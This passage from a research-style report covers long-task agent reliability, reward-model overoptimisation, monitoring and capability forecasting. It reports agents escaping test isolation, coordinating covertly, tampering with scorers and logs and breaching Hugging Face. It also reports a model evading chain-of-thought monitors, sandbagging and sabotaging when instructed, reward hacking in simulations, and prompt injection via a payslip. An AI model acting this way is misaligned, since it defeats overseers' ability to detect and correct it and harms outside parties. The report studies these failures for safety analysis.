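Repeated attempts at the same task provide more evidence about how the hazard changes. If the hazard is constant within tasks, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the hazard is more likely to be rising. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no reliable sign of a falling hazard in any model. For the five most capable models in the older data, the results suggested that the hazard rises at least part of the time.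 In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or only estimated how long they would take.

Zhao's test assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task begins like a short one. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the same results could appear without any build-up of errors. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and performance at high reliability remains very uncertain. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve, although the two fit the data about equally well.

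### Step count and context length

Researchers need to control the number of steps in a task to learn how failure develops within it. Mittal (2026) did this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a study of nine language models and 10,664 attempts. In three of the four kinds of task, the model was given a sequence of operations for updating account balances, tracking a variable among distractions, or editing a short string. In the fourth, it had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain one link at a time, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. A program checked every answer exactly.

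Success usually fell with the number of steps in roughly the way r^H predicts. Mittal compared three shapes of curve for each of the 36 combinations of model and task, and this one fitted best in 28. In most of the others, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. The hidden-chain task produced the sharpest falls:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
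| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

These falls are steeper than a constant error rate per step would produce. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87 per cent of eight-step chains, so at a constant error rate it would have succeeded on about 76 per cent of 16-step chains, but it succeeded on only 13 per cent. The percentages are consistent with only about 15 attempts per condition, so the exact values are uncertain, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

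Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long attempts to 44 per cent in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But models rarely recovered after an error, so many later steps were wrong only because an earlier one was. Accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error never changed, so the decline doesn't show that the hazard rose.

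Language models also have to process more text as a task goes on, so Mittal tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the length of the *context window*, the text a model can use at one time. The first version of each task gave the model one step per turn and kept the full history. The second also gave one step per turn but shortened the history, and the third put all the steps in a single message. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the full history, 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with a single message. An agent that succeeded 80 per cent of the time at two steps would succeed about 41 per cent of the time at 32 steps with the full history, and about 20 per cent with the shortened one.

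Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that context length does not. However, shortening the history in the experiment also removed the agent's own earlier work, so the result is good evidence that careless trimming does harm, but not that long histories are harmless.

The study is also limited because it has one author, uses artificial tasks, and tests none of the leading systems of 2026. Its projections for real workloads are hard to reconcile with its own law. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 per cent success over eight steps, but the law gives 0.61^8, or about 2 per cent. Averaging over very reliable and very unreliable combinations of model and task might explain the higher figure, but then the average reliability is of little use for predicting any one agent's performance.

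### Do other experiments agree?

Other work confirms that long tasks fail more often, but it suggests that context length can matter too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes web agents that completed 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks but under 10 per cent when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context window, but the agents mostly lost track of the goal or repeated useless actions. The review also describes *Context-Folding*, in which an agent works on a subtask separately and then keeps only a short summary of it. Unlike cutting off old text, this lets the agent keep the results it will need later.

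Systems can also get better at recovering from mistakes. In samples of failed attempts that METR staff read for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), GPT-4 tended to repeat unsuccessful actions, while a newer model was markedly better at adapting to its mistakes. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that reliable execution increasingly depends on the software around a model, including how it handles recovery from errors. The survey also finds that no theory yet predicts how performance declines over long tasks.

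### What a pilot on short tasks can miss

A bank that tests its loan agent on 100 five-step tasks and sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident only that the agent's failure rate on such tasks is below about 3 per cent. A 100-step task is as long as 20 five-step tasks. If the agent failed on 3 per cent of five-step tasks and its errors were independent, it would complete only about 55 per cent of 100-step tasks.

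More short tests would narrow that range but would still reveal little about recovery. Suppose two agents each make an error on 1 per cent of steps, and one repairs four in five of its errors if it has at least ten more steps to notice them. On five-step tasks, both succeed 95 per cent of the time. On 50-step tasks, the agent that repairs its errors succeeds about 83 per cent of the time and the other about 61 per cent.

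The bank can measure how well the agent recovers from errors by planting one, such as a wrong salary in the agent's notes, and recording how often the agent finds it, how many steps that takes and whether the final contract is correct. Zhao recommends combining planted errors with repeated runs of the same task, stopped after different numbers of steps, which would help to distinguish failures caused by poor recovery from those caused by harder tasks. Unless the bank measures recovery, a successful pilot on short tasks is weak evidence that the agent can handle long ones. Until the bank has those results, an officer or a simple program can check the figures in each application before the agent uses them to set the terms.

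## Why can goals and safeguards that suit one system fail for a more capable one?

If the bank's supplier puts a more capable language model into the loan agent, the agent will probably make fewer mistakes with payslips. But the bank wrote the agent's goal and tested its safeguards with the old model in mind. The new model may be able to meet the goal or get past a safeguard in ways the old one could not.

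### Optimising a proxy too hard

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a system is optimised more and more strongly for such a score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its judgments of pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and used the large model to measure the answers' true reward.

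One of their methods was *best-of-n selection*, in which a system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The results fitted a simple law:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is a distance between the optimised system and the original one. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For best-of-n selection,

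d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so d is 0 for a single answer, about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and about 3.2 for 60,000. The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward rises from 1.6 at d = 2 to 2.4 at d = 4, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls back to zero at d = 10. A test that stops at d = 4 therefore shows only improvement. These coefficients only illustrate the shape of the curve, since best-of-n selection would need about 24 million answers to each question to reach d = 4.

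A developer who measures the true reward gets some warning, because the gains shrink. In the example, the first unit of d adds 0.9 and the fourth adds only 0.3. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, and tests confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. Developers who see only the proxy score miss this warning because that score keeps rising.

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected quality 1 point above average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but stronger optimisation still improves quality. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better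 in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra words have stopped helping.

Collecting new judgments during optimisation can delay the decline in true reward. For reinforcement learning, the fitted law for true reward is d(α − β ln d). If developers divide the optimisation into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the law implies an extra true reward of βd ln k, provided the coefficients stay the same. With β = 0.1, d = 5 and four rounds, the extra reward is about 0.7.

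Optimising a model harder is different from making it more capable. When Gao and colleagues compared answering models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the true reward peaked at almost the same distance, d, from the starting model for both. But they tested only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that the law relating true reward to d might break down for models that could.

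### How much data a proxy needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the decline depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

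√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, which corresponds to d². Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful limit on K by only about 2.3.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than that for this exact formula. Peak reward also grew slowly when random noise reversed about a third of the judgments.

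Developers should therefore set the limit on optimisation according to the data behind the proxy, and expect large amounts of new data to raise that limit only a little. The study does not test whether more capable models exploit proxies more, because a single 4-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers.

### Agents that exploited flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt varied the capability of agents trained in four simulations with nine flawed rewards. They compared the reward each agent pursued with the result its designers wanted. Their main measure of capability was the number of parameters, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

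| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Did larger models do worse on the true goal? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
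| COVID-19 policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid, a video game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The motorway example shows how an abrupt change can happen. Small models let their cars merge from a slip road, which slowed the traffic slightly, but larger models stopped their cars on the slip road. If 20 cars travel at 60 km/h instead of 50 while one stands still, the average speed rises from 50 to about 57 km/h, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. A developer who extrapolated from the small models would have expected larger models to merge slightly better.

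The proxies were not obviously bad in advance. In most cases, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, even in agents that exploited the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted model. Every detector had an AUROC below 60 per cent on at least one task, so departures from an older system's behaviour are not a dependable warning.

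The count of five failures in nine depends partly on which result one treats as the true goal. In the insulin simulation, larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true goal was to reduce cost, though many patients would prefer the treatment that scored worse. On the other hand, the table's "no" for smooth movement in Riverraid applies only to model size, and longer training with the same flawed reward eventually did lower the true reward.

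Pan and colleagues' agents were small networks, each trained for a single simulation. Language models of 2026 follow written instructions, so their developers can correct some flaws in a goal by explaining what they mean. The abrupt failures are good evidence that a smooth record on weaker systems can be misleading, but they don't show how often this happens with today's models.

### Four ways a passed test can mislead

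Flawed goals would be easier to manage if tests reliably exposed the behaviour they cause. Holden Karnofsky's four problems, on Cold Takes, are reasons to doubt that tests will keep doing so as systems become more capable:

| Karnofsky's label | In plain words | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Lance Armstrong problem | A system may be safe, or good at hiding unsafe behaviour | Researchers study this in real models |
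| The King Lear problem | Good behaviour under human control may end once the system has power | Researchers can study limited versions, but a system taking control of society remains hypothetical |
| The lab mice problem | Today's systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that matters later | Less of an obstacle for studying deception, but still one for abilities that no model has |
| The first contact problem | People have no experience of systems far more capable than themselves | Hypothetical |

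The Lance Armstrong problem is named after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his use of drugs. Suppose that developers retrain a deceptive model and then detect less deception. This could mean that the model has become more honest, that it has become better at deceiving them, or that it now deceives people only when it expects to succeed. Good results are even harder to interpret if the model can also recognise when it is being tested.

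To explain the King Lear problem, Karnofsky compares AI systems to Volkswagen cars that limited their emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators can measure a car's exhaust on the road, but no one can safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to disempower people, so the most important evidence may come too late to use.

The lab mice problem has changed most since Karnofsky wrote about it. He described systems that were not advanced enough to deceive and manipulate people. Developers can now study some deception directly, so the problem increasingly concerns abilities that even the latest models lack.

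### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitor, which may be another language model, can read these steps for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. For example, the bank's monitor might detect the agent's written plan to invent a missing salary before the figure reaches a contract.

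This safeguard, monitoring a model's written reasoning, assumes that the model must write out its reasoning to do difficult tasks, and that it can't easily adapt the text to hide its plans. Both assumptions had some support. In 13 evaluations across 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. In other research, it found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. But according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers expressed early doubts, co-writing a 2025 paper that described the method as valuable but "fragile".

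The second assumption became weaker with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is easier to instruct about its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or at least better able to control it. It also states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports that the measure of control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

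These results show what Astra can do when instructed to hide, not what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that the model was concealing messages inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. With more capable models, however, the risk could extend to harder tasks. A task that one model can do only by writing out twenty steps may need no written steps from a more capable model, which would leave a monitor with nothing to read.

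### Is Astra safer or harder to check?

Greater capability can also improve a model's behaviour and the tools for checking it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A fraudster might add a line to a payslip telling the loan agent to approve the application. The share of attacks that OpenAI's models resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480.

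OpenAI achieved this partly by using an automated attacker to train the model, so more capable AI helped strengthen the safeguard. The test attacks came from the same family of attackers, so the figure may not hold against attackers that use different methods. OpenAI also tested Astra on jailbreaks, which are prompts intended to overcome a model's refusals. Half of the fixed test prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, and Astra still did well.

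OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in a simulation. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as many times as Sol. This is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it.

Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor flags 90 of them. If the monitor flags 45 of Astra's tasks, Astra may have misbehaved in 50 tasks, with the monitor still catching 90 per cent, or in 100 tasks, with the monitor catching only 45 per cent. Nothing in OpenAI's results suggests that detection fell this much in ordinary work, but the flags alone cannot rule it out. To tell which explanation is right, OpenAI would need tasks where it knows, without relying on the monitor, whether the model misbehaved.

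On 9 September, OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card, writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also clarified that *oversight gaming* means that a model reasons about how OpenAI will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI measures this from the chain of thought, so a model that writes less about grading would appear to game oversight less.

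Greater capability only partly explains the loss of monitorability. Astra is more capable of following instructions about how to write its reasoning, but it also uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through some of their layers repeatedly so that the model can do more processing before it writes anything. Forkast links this design to the less readable reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

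OpenAI has not published an experiment that varies capability and architecture separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Either way, a bank whose monitor worked with Sol needs to run new tests with Astra, including tests in which the bank tells the agent to hide something.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards.

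OpenAI asked outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Together with OpenAI's own report, their findings show which assumptions failed:

| What the evaluation depended on | What happened |
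|---|---|
| Isolation would keep the agents off the internet | The agents got online and entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then Hugging Face's systems |
| Separate test environments would keep the agents apart | About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board |
| The score would measure cybersecurity skill | The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours |
| Staff would recognise trouble early | OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them |

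Early accounts described an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's data sets for material that would help them pass the test. Investigators later focused more on the scoring program. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings describes days of coordinated work to make the scorer accept cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs.

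Both accounts fit the pattern of a system pursuing a proxy. That pattern doesn't require any intent to harm Hugging Face, and one of the company's employees told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The score was meant to measure skill at the task, but the agents found other ways to raise it. Gao and colleagues had excluded this sort of deliberate manipulation from their law because their models weren't capable of it, but by 2026 agents were doing it outside the limits the laboratory had intended.

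The incident was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. One badly designed test can't explain all of these cases, but the count doesn't give a failure rate without the number of tasks the agents attempted.

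### How much of the breach was due to capability?

A much weaker model in the same environment would probably have failed the evaluation and stayed inside. Capability was therefore necessary for the breach, but the model doesn't appear to have been exceptionally large, and several other conditions also mattered.

A safeguard that is adequate for one agent may fail for a thousand equally capable ones. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 per cent. If the agents can communicate, all of them can then use the discovery. A test with a single agent would be unlikely to reveal the flaw.

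Other causes were ordinary failures of security and management. The agents exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure that skilled human attackers might also have used. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards in its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had a suitable safeguard but wasn't using it. OpenAI made this judgment after the event, and detecting an attack doesn't guarantee stopping it, but the judgment weakens the claim that no available safeguard could have worked on these models.

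OpenAI also had time to respond. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents already exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, which Hugging Face had already done.

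These warnings make the incident weaker evidence for the strong form of the long-horizon claim, because they were minor versions of the same failure. OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, which seems fair, because better isolation might have kept the agents off the internet but would not have stopped them from trying to cheat. The loss of monitorability in Astra is better evidence for the strong form, because tests on models that could hardly control their written reasoning could not have shown how a monitor would perform against a model that can control it.

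After the breach, OpenAI tightened isolation and expanded its monitoring of chains of thought. But eight days after publishing its account of the incident, it released a model whose chains of thought are harder to monitor reliably. Isolation and monitoring can still support each other if they fail for different reasons, since one may then catch what the other misses.

Written reasoning also helped people understand the breach afterwards. In posts archived by The Code, an investigator says the team used AI tools and had no strong reason to suspect them of sabotage. By the investigator's account, the team got a pretty good overall understanding of how the agents reasoned, including whether they knew their actions were unwanted. The investigator expects such work to get harder. If later models write down less of their reasoning, or learn to shape it for a reader, investigators will have less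 evidence of what the agents knew and intended.

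## How well can the abilities of later systems be predicted?

If a bank knew a year ahead that its supplier's models would be able to evade a monitor, it would have time to replace the monitor. Jacob Steinhardt's 2022 essay *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* describes three starting points for such forecasts, which he calls anchors: existing machine learning systems, humans, and thought experiments about ideal systems. Nearly all the measurements come from existing systems, so nearly all the forecasts that anyone can check are based on those systems.

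### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and 90 per cent gives 0.11. Developers average the loss over a large body of text.

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates this average to the resources used in training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used form:

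L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and developers fit the constants to results from small models. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large the model became. If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term, whether the model had a million parameters or a billion. Developers can therefore use small models to predict the loss of a large one. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

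The bank needs to know whether the next model can draft a valid contract or forge a payslip, and loss predicts this much less reliably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on only 18 tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, it jumped, got worse, changed direction, or had no clear trend.

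Small differences between experiments also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other details. On BoolQ, a reading test, one study's models seemed to show no trend because their losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects. They think better methods may make these forecasts more reliable.

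The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and architecture. A supplier's next model will usually be trained on new data, so the bank cannot assume that the old relation between loss and ability still holds.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Smaller versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model, rose sharply only at 68 billion parameters and with at least four times as much computation. The threshold for one family of models was therefore a poor predictor of the threshold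 for another.

Experts can also misjudge why a system fails. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design to GPT-3 but used about eight times as much computation in training, later scored above chance.

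In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has five tokens, and that the model gets each one right independently with probability e^(−L), where L is its loss. It gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−5L), by the same multiplication that makes long tasks fail more often. The table follows a series of models, each with half the loss of the one before:

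| Loss per token | Each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | 0.3 |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model has about a 50% chance of getting every answer at least partly wrong. A researcher who counts only perfect answers may then conclude that it can't do the task at all, even though it gets more than a third of the tokens right.

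Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of them relied on one of two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

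Many reported jumps in ability resulted from the way tests were scored, but some were real. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found abrupt improvement on two standard tests even when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers.

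A gradual measure helps a forecaster only if it can be converted into the result people care about. A contract with one wrong figure may be useless to the bank, so the column for whole answers reflects the bank's experience better than the column for wrong tokens. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not predict from this when the scores would rise. Partial credit can still provide a warning, because if the bank records how far an agent gets when told to hide a false salary from the monitor, it may see progress before the agent first succeeds.

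### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues developed a way to predict when a model will start to succeed at a task on which existing models do no better than guess. It relies on *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of the task. In simplified form, the method has four steps:

1. Collect saved versions of a small model from different points in its training.
2. Fine-tune each version on different numbers of examples. With more examples, weaker versions start to succeed.
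3. For each number of examples, D, find the loss E at which performance begins to rise, and fit the curve E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.
4. Extend the curve down to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models from the same family with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then withheld the later versions of the small model to find out how early they could have made a successful prediction:

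| Test | How much more compute the first successful model needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

We can convert these ratios into time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of roughly four to six each year since 2010. At that rate, a fourfold lead gives 9 to 12 months' notice, and a twofold lead gives about five or six months. The real notice would be shorter because developers also find ways to get more ability from the same compute.

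Forecasts can reach much further ahead once an ability has begun to appear. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. OpenAI used models with a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that smaller models could already partly do. A thousandfold increase in compute would take four to five years at the same rate of growth. The bank can therefore expect much better forecasts of how an existing skill will improve than of when a new one will appear.

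The method also requires someone to name the ability in advance and collect examples of it. That is possible for programming problems or forged payslips, but not for a form of misuse that nobody has thought of. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) concludes that there is still no theory of which tasks models will master just by being made larger. Fine-tuning may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Snell and colleagues tried the method on difficult programming problems and predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters. The largest version had 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction.

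Chance affects the timing too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ten training runs, each with different random starting values, at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average.

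The ability appeared when parts of the model called attention heads learned which earlier tokens to use. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these attention patterns into a version saved just before the ability appeared, that version gained most of the ability. If the ability appears suddenly but at a different moment in each training run, the average over many runs still rises gradually. A developer usually trains only one very large model, and can predict its abilities only as probabilities.

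Developers may get better warnings by looking inside a model during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tracked when models formed a simpler attention head that usually appears before the ability to continue repeated sequences. The order in which 30 small models formed this head almost exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The head typically gave warning about 15 per cent of the training run in advance.

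Howe also designed an artificial language in which the simpler head was useful for another reason. In that language, relying on that head alone produced a false alarm in all ten runs in which the model could not acquire the ability, while a combined rule based on more of the mechanism produced none. This single-author study covers small models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understand, so it doesn't yet offer a similar warning for deception or hacking.

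*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) takes a less demanding approach, predicting an easily measured proxy at later points in training instead of the final test score. On one difficult knowledge test, its forecasts explained 97 per cent of the variation. On a small set of competition mathematics problems, the proxy tracked accuracy less closely. Like Howe's method, this gives a developer a forecast during a training run, but a customer would see it only if the developer shared it.

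### Extrapolating the task time horizon

Another approach is to measure each new model and extend the trend. METR's task time horizon, measured in skilled-human time, provides a test of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR's published estimate of the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months. After 346 days, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, that trend gives

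60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes

or 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, nearly four times as long. Later estimates of the doubling time, including those in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), give very different answers from the same starting point:

| Doubling time | Models used for the estimate | Predicted horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Since 2019, original tasks | 3.2 hours |
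| 165 days | Since 2023, original tasks | 4.3 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, enlarged set of tasks | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, enlarged set of tasks | 14.8 hours |

The 89-day figure comes closest, but METR published it only a week before Opus 4.6 appeared and had fitted it to models from 2024 and 2025, so most of the growth it seems to predict had already happened. A fairer test starts with Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. For Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, the 89-day trend predicts 8.7 hours and the 207-day trend predicts 6.3 hours, which are both too low.

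However, the measurement of Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record* reports METR's original estimate as about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR corrected the estimate to 12 hours in March 2026. If the interval is still roughly right, it excludes the old trend's full-year forecast of 3.2 hours but includes both ten-week forecasts. This is therefore good evidence that growth became faster, but one new model could not establish how much faster.

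*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets. If that share is 1 per cent, a developer can increase it fiftyfold without a larger budget, but if it is already 50 per cent, the developer can at most double it. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning.

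A slowdown is hard to predict from the measurements alone. METR found that exponential growth fitted its early data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. But an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks almost the same as an exponential at first, and small differences in the early data can greatly change the estimate of its ceiling.

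A more recent forecast was also too low. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that models' time horizon on tasks completed without written reasoning might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers put Astra's horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra did especially well on tasks with many dependent steps. Its looped architecture is a plausible cause, and forecasters could not have predicted from earlier models' results how much it would add.

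### When a test becomes too easy

Forecasters need a record of past results, and the record on any one test ends when models can do nearly all of it, which researchers call *saturation*. Scores on MMLU rose from about 44 per cent in 2020 to more than 86 per cent for several models by 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, while human experts score about 90. If each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last, scores rise from 86 per cent to 93, then to 96.5 and 98.25. The error rate halves each time, but the gains in score become so small that sampling error or a few faulty questions can hide them.

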